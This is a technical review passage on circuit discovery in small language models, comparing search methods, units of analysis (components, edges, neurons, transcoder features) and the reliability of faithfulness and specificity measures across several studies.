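A task can have a stable and important group of neurons even if that group makes up little of each prompt's circuit. Each circuit has to include 10% of the model's neurons, about 24,000 in Gemma 2 2B, even if far fewer matter. The neurons that recur across at least half of a task's prompts number about 2,200 on average, or 1% of all the model's neurons. Switching off the recurring neurons for addition removed all of the model's accuracy on sums.

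Padding is not the whole explanation, because neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse at every circuit size that Li and Subramani tried. The neurons important to one task also affected other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks by 26% to 31%.

Consistency also changes as a model learns. In OLMo-2-1B, component reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined, meaning that prompts of the same task came to depend on more varied components. This differs from the change Tigges and colleagues saw, in which heads swapped roles during training while the algorithm stayed the same.

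### Two search methods, two circuits

A circuit should not depend much on the method used to find it, but in Li and Subramani's results, the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index (shared components divided by all components in either) of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

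One reason is that the methods measure slightly different things. Unlike EAP-IG, Li and Subramani's version of RelP takes its gradient from the corrupted prompt alone, which corresponds to denoising. It also treats each head's attention pattern as fixed, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small work. Both circuits may therefore contain real parts of the computation, but neither can be called the circuit for the task without naming the method.

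### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit search would reveal that its prompts required two different mechanisms. They mixed prompts from unrelated tasks in equal numbers and searched for one circuit. For GPT-2 Small, they mixed indirect object identification with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

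| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on indirect objects | Faithfulness on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences only | -0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each circuit found on a single task fails on the other task, and the sequence circuit does worse on indirect objects than no circuit at all. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks is about as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit, so someone who saw only its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

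Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 27% appear in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the indirect-object circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 2% in neither. The search evidently combined two circuits. Since the mixed circuit is no larger than the others, about a third of the edges in the indirect-object circuit must have been dispensable. This suggests that a 5% circuit has enough spare edges to hide a second mechanism.

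Indirect-object prompts had to make up only 30% of the data for the mixed circuit to reach 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on those prompts alone. Searching with activation patching instead of gradients gave a similar result, with the mixed circuit scoring 0.84 on indirect objects and 0.46 on sequences.

The effect does not always occur. In the much larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, edge attribution patching on a mixture of addition and another task returned a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on the other task. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a search can merge mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score.

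### Variants of one task

Even a single task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item. For example, they replaced "Mary and John" with "Person X and Person Y". They also included entity binding, in which the prompt lists what is in several boxes and the model has to name the contents of one.

They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and tested it on the others. If f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D, the loss from using variant i's circuit on variant j is

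shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).

A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the variation expected from testing on a different sample of prompts. The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
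| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The best evidence that two kinds of prompt use separate mechanisms is that each kind's circuit fails on the other. In all three models, circuits for prompts with names failed on prompts with letters, and vice versa. In entity binding, the failures involved the last of eight boxes. One-way failures can also be large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scored 0.93 on them.

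For addition, the low number of two-way transfers is misleading. Rai and colleagues tested addition only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the largest shortfall was 0.03 and faithfulness never fell below 0.90. The two one-way failures counted as failures only because addition scores varied so little that a tiny loss stood out. The edges of the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had a Jaccard index of only 0.35, yet either circuit worked almost as well as the other. Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms.

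Even two searches on the same variant find different circuits. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts in half and ran the search on each half, the two circuits had an index of 0.58. The median index was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way, so most of the mismatch between variants could come from the search.

This matters for the one-way failures, because the test for failure allows for variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit that the search happens to find. The GPT-2 Small results are concerning, though the model contributed only ten of the 136 pairs. Three of the ten transferred both ways, six one way and one neither way. The circuit found on prompts that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") worked well on all seven variants of indirect object identification. It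 outperformed the circuits found on four of the other variants and fell short of the remaining two by at most 0.06.

If one circuit can work on every variant, many of the failures in GPT-2 Small probably came from searches that found poor circuits. But such a circuit could be a mixture of mechanisms, as the experiment with two tasks showed. We can't tell from faithfulness alone which explanation is right.

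### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They score every edge separately for each prompt and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each prompt's pattern of marked edges into 20 numbers, then use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns. An ordinary circuit search then finds one circuit per group.

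This produced seven groups from a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts in GPT-2 Small, each with prompts from only one task. Circuits from the four indirect-object groups worked on indirect-object prompts and mostly failed on sequences, while circuits from the other three groups did the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked moderately well on both kinds of prompt. Some of the indirect-object groups also matched a variant of the task, such as prompts with three people.

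Within a single task, the method worked best on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in both directions, where it was least needed. It put the two variants in each pair into largely separate groups, and the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of groups to form within a task, which researchers would not normally know.

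They present the groups as hypotheses, which seems right. Clustering uses the same attribution scores as the search, so any errors in the scores carry over to the groups. People also have to work out what the prompts in a group have in common. Someone studying capitals might find France and Japan in different groups and not know why.

### Circuits for single prompts

Another response is to find a separate circuit for every prompt and see afterwards which ones agree. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* does this for indirect object identification with a method that needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. It explains why each head attends where it does. The score that determines how much a head at token d attends to token s is

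score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the internal vectors at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix specific to the head. The researchers split Ω into pairs of directions and split each vector into the contributions of earlier components. Each contribution along one direction is a possible signal to the head. They remove the most influential signals until the head no longer attends to s, then repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

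The resulting circuits varied systematically. In GPT-2 Small, they formed two groups, depending on whether the sentence named the receiver or the giver first. Which of the 15 sentence templates was used made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that depended on the wording instead. A circuit averaged over all the prompts would hide this difference between the models.

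The name mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 Small's groups but receives very different signals in each. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the receiver comes first, this cue would pick the wrong person, and head 9.9 uses more general signs of a repeated structure. A list of components would not show this difference, because head 9.9 would be listed with the same job in both cases.

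Rai and colleagues' results partly agree. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on receiver-first prompts scored only 0.52 on giver-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on giver-first prompts. The giver-first circuit did almost as well on receiver-first prompts as the circuit found on them (0.55 compared with 0.59). A search with real patching showed the same asymmetry. So the model does seem to use different connections for the two name orders, though a circuit found on one order can include most of the connections needed for the other.

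Changing the language had a similar effect to changing the word order. The multilingual model mGPT reused many of the same components for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but some of the signals between those components were language-specific. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, both in mGPT and in Gemma-2 2B. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only six pairs of languages.

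These circuits are only partly readable. A language model proposed a description of each signal, and the signal counted as interpretable if the description fit passages where the signal was strong better than it fit random passages. By this fairly easy standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also does not trace what caused the output of MLP blocks, so it is better suited to studying how a model selects a name from the prompt than how it recalls a capital.

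### When a single prompt is too little evidence

Differences between single-prompt circuits need to be interpreted carefully, as Wu and Barez (2026) show in *Query Circuits*. They used EAP-IG to find one circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification as a whole and a separate circuit for each prompt, with a limit of 1,000 edges (3% of the total). The shared circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while the single-prompt circuits recovered less than 50% on average, even though each had to work for only one prompt.

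They blame noise in the gradients and the fact that the scores don't account for how edges work together. Averaging over many prompts dilutes an edge that scores highly only by accident, which isn't possible with a single prompt. In one example, the circuit found on the original prompt failed to explain the model's answer, but circuits found on paraphrases explained it. The model used essentially the same mechanism for the original and the paraphrases. Some of the inconsistency that Li and Subramani measured, especially among neurons, may have the same cause, because each of their prompt circuits also relies on scores from a single prompt.

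Wu and Barez search for better circuits on several paraphrases and keep the best result. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, a plain EAP-IG search on astronomy questions needed about 100,000 edges to do better than a random choice. With their method, 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on an average question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They also report compact circuits for arithmetic prompts.

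They also had to change the measure of success. On one marketing question, the model's preference for the right answer was -0.04 with the real prompt and -0.16 with the corrupted one, and the circuit alone scored 0.10. Ordinary faithfulness came out at 2.15, because the gap between the two prompts was so small. Wu and Barez instead measure how far the circuit is from the full model in either direction:

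score = 1 − min(|(m_q − c_q) / (m_q − m_q′)|, 1),

where m_q and m_q′ are the model's results on the real and corrupted prompts and c_q is the circuit's result on the real one. For the marketing question, this gives 0.

Searching for the best of several circuits favours those that happen to score well on the one prompt they are meant to explain, and there are no other prompts on which to check them. A compact circuit for "36 + 59 =" would be more convincing if it also worked for "37 + 58 =".

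### Evidence that arithmetic has its own circuit

In October 2026, Kisako and colleagues reported results more favourable to task circuits. They found that arithmetic circuits were stable whether a sum used numerals or number words, and were largely separate from the circuits for linguistic tasks. Their five models include Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in which Li and Subramani found almost no component-level specificity.

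The numeral result also seems to conflict with de Varda and colleagues' finding that circuits for digits and words overlap little. But they compared individual MLP units, while Kisako and colleagues compared edges between larger parts of the model. Digits and words could use the same edges while activating somewhat different neurons.

Rai and colleagues provide independent support for a separate arithmetic circuit, though only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition, 0.04 on indirect objects and -0.17 on entity binding. The circuits for those two other tasks scored 0.15 and 0.12 on addition. The sequence completion circuit was less distinct, scoring 0.55 on addition.

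*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) had compared circuits for formal tasks, which concern grammar and fluent text, with circuits for functional tasks, which concern things like reasoning and recalling facts. Across ten tasks and five models, the circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another. By overlap alone, the models had no common circuit for grammar. Tests of how well one task's circuit could perform another task did show a separation between formal and functional tasks, so overlap and transfer again supported different conclusions about the same circuits.

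### Edges or components, transfer or ablation

Li and Subramani scored components, while Kisako and colleagues and Rai and colleagues scored edges. Li and Subramani also switched circuits off, whereas Rai and colleagues tested specificity by leaving only the circuit intact. Either difference could produce the conflict.

Comparing the connections between components, called edges, can distinguish tasks that use the same components. Suppose addition and indirect object identification use the same ten components, and each task uses 15 edges, five of which are shared. The Jaccard index is 1 for the components and 5/25, or 0.2, for the edges. Switching off the components would damage both tasks equally, although information takes mostly different routes in each.

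The choice of test also matters because correct results from the same model can support opposite conclusions about whether a circuit is specific to one task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both tasks need the same 14 MLP blocks and that each also needs three attention heads of its own. Switching off the indirect-object circuit removes the 14 blocks, so addition fails and the circuit looks unspecific. Keeping only that circuit removes addition's three heads, so addition fails again, but now the circuit looks specific.

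There is good evidence that a circuit's measured specificity depends on the unit of analysis. When Li and Subramani switched from components to neurons in the same test, the specificity gap under EAP-IG rose from 0.7 to 29.4 points. They did not test edges separately, so we can't be sure edges would behave like neurons.

The evidence about the choice of test is less direct. When Li and Subramani removed only the components exclusive to the addition circuit, the model failed at addition, while the other tasks were mostly unaffected. We would expect this if addition used its own components as well as a large shared core. Removing the components exclusive to indirect object identification had little effect on that task, so the same explanation does not obviously apply there. Backup heads could be one reason for the small effect.

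The size of the circuits is a more plausible cause than the value used to replace missing parts. A component circuit that includes most of a model's MLP blocks is unlikely to pass a specificity test based on ablation, regardless of how the model performs the task. The replacement value probably matters little, because Li and Subramani got nearly the same results with zeros and averages.

Gemma-2-2B would be a natural model for settling this, since Li and Subramani have studied it, as have Kisako and colleagues. Researchers could take one addition circuit made of components and another made of edges, then apply both tests to each. If switching off the edge circuit also damaged unrelated tasks, the separation that Kisako and colleagues report would probably concern only a small part of the computation. If it damaged only arithmetic, the component circuit's lack of specificity would mostly result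 from using units that are too large.

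## Whether the answer depends on the unit of analysis

Units that are too large also make a circuit hard to read. For example, a circuit of heads and MLP blocks can show that head 14.7 in GPT-2 Medium feeds the MLP block of layer 17. It doesn't show what information the head sends or what the block does with it, because the head's output is a long vector and the block contains thousands of neurons.

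Researchers could explain the name movers in GPT-2 Small without using units smaller than attention heads, but stored facts and sums depend more on MLP blocks. A concept-level circuit for facts or sums, with parts that represent something like "France" or "capital city", therefore needs units smaller than a block.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, which complicates using them as the unit of analysis even though they are the obvious candidates. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them.

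### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder gives the model's concepts more room by rewriting a short vector as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe it with two equations:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is a vector from the language model, z is the list of feature activations, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. The function f sets negative values to zero. The list z is often at least 32 times as long as h. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b so that ĥ stays close to h while few features are active at once.

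To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages where the feature was most active. They also look at which next words the feature makes more or less likely. The label is a judgement made by a person or another language model, and researchers have not agreed on how best to evaluate it.

A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features can stand in for the block's calculation. An autoencoder only redescribes a vector that the model has already computed. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block. A cross-layer transcoder has features that read from one layer and help predict the outputs of that layer's block and all later blocks. This can make circuits smaller, but the transcoder is harder to train.

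### A feature circuit for subject-verb agreement

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used autoencoder features as the parts of a circuit. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) using four kinds of sentence.

| Position of the verb | Prompt | Right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after the subject | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
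| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

They trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, with 64 features for each number in the vector. They then wrote each vector x as

x = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a fixed offset and ε is the error, meaning whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

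As an invented example with no offset, suppose the vector at "parents" is (3.0, 2.0). A "plural noun" feature with direction (1, 0) has an activation of 2.8, and a "subject of the sentence" feature with direction (0, 1) has one of 1.9. Together they give (2.8, 1.9), so the error is (0.2, 0.1). Adding the error back restores the original vector exactly, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Researchers can then treat the features and the error as parts of the model. In Pythia-70M, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the vectors.

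The search resembles the searches for components. Marks and colleagues changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, estimated the effect of each feature and error term with integrated gradients, and kept those above a threshold. They selected the connections between these in the same way.

Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Switching off a few parts of the feature circuit eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while getting the same result with neurons required switching off hundreds. Hired raters also found features significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

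The comparison somewhat favors the features, because one error term can contain far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream errors, performance collapsed, but removing only the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage. They also left the first two layers intact when testing faithfulness, reasoning that early components deal with specific words and might not carry over to new sentences.

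The circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" is small enough to label by hand and has two paths. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and generally promote verbs that match. The other path starts in the same way, but further features detect the relative clause and carry information about the subject's number to the end of it, where the model predicts the verb. This circuit overlaps heavily with the one for prepositional phrases, so Pythia-70M seems to handle the two structures in much the same way. It overlaps less with the circuits for the other two kinds of sentence.

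A list of heads cannot provide this kind of explanation. However, the labelled circuit had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21. A larger circuit would be more faithful but harder to label, and nobody yet knows whether the parts left out follow the same two paths.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt and does not require a corrupted prompt. Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is unpublished, from the features of a cross-layer transcoder.

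The researchers run the prompt and record where every attention head attends and how the normalisation layers scale their inputs. They then freeze these values, replace the MLP neurons with transcoder features, and add error terms to correct for any difference from the real model. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and words in the prompt. A single backward pass from a feature gives the size of every contribution to it.

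Hanna and colleagues show a graph of this kind for the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" in Gemma-2-2B. One of its features responds to the ends of plural subjects. Suppose a later feature that promotes "are" receives 1.5 from the plural feature at "keys", -0.3 from a singular feature at "cabinet" and 0.6 from error terms. Its total input is 1.8, a third of which is unexplained. If most contributions in a graph come from error terms, the graph may miss the mechanism altogether.

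A full graph is too dense to read, so researchers remove parts with little influence on the answer and group similar features by hand. The numbers on the connections are exact for the frozen replacement model, but the original model may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore test their groups by changing the same features in the original model.

Some of these tests are less informative than they look. In a common version, the researchers hold everything up to a chosen layer at its altered value, so a change there cannot spread from feature to feature. The effects up to that layer then automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which may not agree with the graph.

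When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppressing its Dallas features also weakened its Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. This supports the view that the place and the relation are separate inputs, though the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas towards Austin alongside the two-step route.

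Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, judge that about a quarter of their graphs succeed. This doesn't mean that only a quarter of the model's behaviours have readable circuits, because a graph can fail when the transcoder reconstructs the model poorly, even if a better set of features would reveal a simple mechanism. They also say that the published examples are successes and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does.

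Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. Like the version of RelP that Li and Subramani used, an ordinary attribution graph ignores a component's effect on where later heads attend, so it would leave out the central step in indirect object identification. The older circuits of attention heads can therefore be more informative than a graph of features for relations in which the answer is in the prompt.

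### What open tools allow on small models

The *circuit-tracer* library builds these graphs with pre-trained transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Gemma-2-2B runs on a free online service, and users can make graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3 4B on the website Neuronpedia without programming. By default, a graph covers the most likely next tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, up to ten.

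Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas test in Gemma-2-2B. They found a group of Texas features for the Dallas prompt and a group of California features for the same question about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by -4 and set the California features to ten times their usual value, in layers 16 to 21. The model's original top answer, "Austin", fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" replaced it at 30%.

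This is stronger evidence than the MicroLens finding that "Texas" becomes readable before "Austin" in Gemma-3-4B-it, because the answer changed to match the state that the researchers put in. It is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, can use the state as an intermediate step. But the changes the researchers made were much larger than anything in a normal run, and they tested only one pair of cities. The test also doesn't rule out a shortcut like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

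In a second test, Hanna and colleagues separated content from language. Given the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Gemma-2-2B normally continues with "baloncesto". The graph had one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish. When they reversed the Spanish features during generation, the model switched to English but still wrote about basketball.

Users of these tools still label and group most features by hand, and Hanna and colleagues say that nobody knows how to combine graphs of single prompts into one mechanism for a task. Even if the graphs for France and Japan looked alike, that would not establish that the model has a circuit for capitals. The feature modules for countries and relations in Gemma 2 2B come closer to establishing one, because the same modules recurred across prompts.

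### A test on a circuit that was already known

The greater-than task in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) is a useful check on transcoders because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found the MLP neurons involved. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the model and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

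They took the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers, then varied the starting year and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible end year. Several features looked relevant. The one that contributed most to "18" responds to late dates in lists of years, including a date in Roman numerals. Another responds before the largest number in a series, including series of prices and percentages, so it isn't specific to dates.

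But the features did not combine into a clean comparison of the two years. The first feature promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. These narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table more than the neurons in the original study do. One fairly influential feature even promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction.

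The search also found a feature that promotes even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests it represents opposition in general. If so, GPT-2 Small might use the same feature for opposites such as hot and cold, but the researchers did not test this.

The transcoder may have split one mechanism into many special cases, or it may have exposed special cases that the original study averaged away. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and thinks that averaging over several could give a cleaner circuit. It also measured each feature in isolation and didn't switch any of them off, so its results are weaker causal evidence than the original experiments. The older circuit for this relation is also easier to read.

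### Neurons as the units after all

The comparison in Pythia-70M suggested that circuits built from neurons are too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier researchers measured the wrong numbers. An MLP block computes each neuron's activation, then mixes all the activations into one output vector. Researchers had often counted each entry of this vector as a neuron, although each entry combines the effects of thousands of actual neurons.

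The paper repeats the agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, which is above the size limit for small models. The researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. Circuits of true neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output entries. Autoencoder features did slightly better than neuron activations when the researchers scored the parts with integrated gradients, but the gap closed when they used RelP. With about 200 neurons, the circuit reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and replacing those neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of that preference.

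| Study | Model | Units | Size of the agreement circuit | Performance it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Features and errors | Under 100 | Most |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Neurons, as they defined them | About 1,500 | Half |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neuron activations | About 200 | Nearly all |

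In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of neuron activations were again about a hundred times smaller than those made of output entries, and came close to those made of autoencoder features. Using 16,000 or 65,000 features per autoencoder made little difference. So the main result holds for at least one small model. Neurons also have an advantage over autoencoder features because they are the model's own parts and leave no reconstruction error to explain.

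This finding may not hold for every small model. The researchers suggest that newer MLP blocks, which multiply two signals, may help keep neurons specialised. Llama and Gemma models have these blocks, but GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M have an older type.

Many of the neurons in the Llama circuit fit the task. For "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Neurons that reflect the subject's number are mostly active at "secretaries" and "near" in the middle layers, while neurons for the verb's form are active at "cars" in the last few layers. Marks and colleagues described broadly the same order in Pythia-70M.

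Other neurons are harder to interpret. Some mean one thing when their activation is positive and another when it is negative, so the researchers describe each sign separately. Several automatic descriptions also have no obvious link to agreement. The connections are a bigger obstacle to interpretation. A list of 200 neurons is short enough to inspect, but when the researchers removed connections as well as neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the performance, which is too many to read in a diagram.

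### Capitals and opposites in neurons

The same paper traces the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoder features.

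To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each by a factor between -4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups, all except "state", changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions about different cities. Changing only that neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is evidence that an interpretable neuron can serve one relation across different subjects. But the neuron controls the last step, which is only one part of a circuit, and the 23 labelled neurons are less than a tenth of those the search returned. The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret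 easily.

The result was different for opposites. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages. They looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer separated one group of prompts, such as all those about "hot", from the rest.

Hundreds of neurons were linked to a language, and dozens were linked to a word or to the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. One neuron responded to words for "cold" in both German and Spanish. Neurons for words were in the early and middle layers, while those for scales were only in the middle layers. But no single neuron marked the relation "opposite of" on every prompt, whereas one neuron did mark the relation in the question about capitals on every prompt.

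The neuron results fit the failed attempts to transfer an antonym module in Gemma 2 2B, and they avoid the problem that large changes to features can break the model. A model might find the opposite of "hot" by combining the word with its scale, without a separate part for "opposite". The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers sorted the neurons by estimated contribution and did not report steering them. The relation could also be spread over several neurons or carried by attention heads, which the search did not examine.

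Another weakness of neuron circuits is that they can change from prompt to prompt. In smaller models, Li and Subramani found that few of the neurons important for one prompt recurred across the task. The capital neuron shows that an influential neuron can recur even if much of the circuit around it changes.

### Changing the model or splitting its weights

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This addresses the problem of the 100,000 connections, but it makes the model less capable at a given size. A readable circuit in such a model shows that a transformer can perform a task in a simple way. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B were trained without this restriction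 and may perform the same task differently.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) divided a model's weights into simpler pieces without changing the model. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed about 205 of them on average at each token.

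A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token. The method then requires that switching off any combination of the remaining pieces, wholly or partly, has little effect on the output. This is stricter than switching them all off together. Suppose one piece adds 2 to the score of "are" and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both must be counted as important. During training, the method searches for the combinations that change the output most.

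This requirement also makes the method less likely to produce ever narrower pieces. When Braun and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features when given more, often by splitting a broad feature into several specialised ones. The narrow greater-than features in GPT-2 Small might come from such splitting, though nobody has tested that.

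The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features in a test where a language model had to spot the odd passage out. However, they do not fully account for the model. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Braun and colleagues also found damaging combinations easily when they ran the search for longer.

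In the attention layers, some pieces had clear roles, such as responding to forms of "to be" or to words like "there" that often come before them. The most relevant finding for circuits of heads is that most of the pieces that determine where the model attends had weights in every head of their layer. Braun and colleagues call this weak evidence that mechanisms are spread across heads, because a piece can have weights in a head without that head affecting the result. If further tests confirm that mechanisms are spread this way, a search that scores one head at a time could split a single mechanism among several heads and underestimate each head's importance.

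## What a found or missing circuit shows

A circuit search can miss a mechanism because it uses the wrong units, and it can return a circuit that scores well even though the model normally reaches the answer another way. Researchers therefore need further assumptions to conclude from a search result how a small model names capitals or adds numbers, and they can test many of these assumptions.

### Why a high score allows several explanations

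A circuit for capitals with a faithfulness of 0.90 can evidently reproduce most of the model's performance on that task. To conclude that the model finds capitals this way, we also have to assume that no other circuit would score as well and that only one description of the circuit's parts fits their behaviour.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, then accept either case. Both procedures give the right answer for every input, so we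 can only tell them apart by looking inside the network.

Examining the inside of a network with six hidden neurons left more than 45,000 possible explanations of how it worked. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 of them reproduced its answers perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each of these circuits with logical operations that matched their activity, and found an average of 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit.

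They also took two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each procedure's intermediate steps should. They found perfect matches for both procedures, with 159 different ways in total of assigning the steps to neurons. Several different explanations can therefore pass every causal test.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from procedures. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, which gives some hope for language models, since they must fit many tasks into the same weights. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits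 in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each, so this is little evidence about what happens at scale.

Having several valid explanations of a model's behavior may not be a problem for someone who only wants to predict or control the model. It matters more when asking whether the model has an interpretable circuit for "capital of", because one explanation might include such a circuit and another might not.

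### Competing circuits in GPT-2

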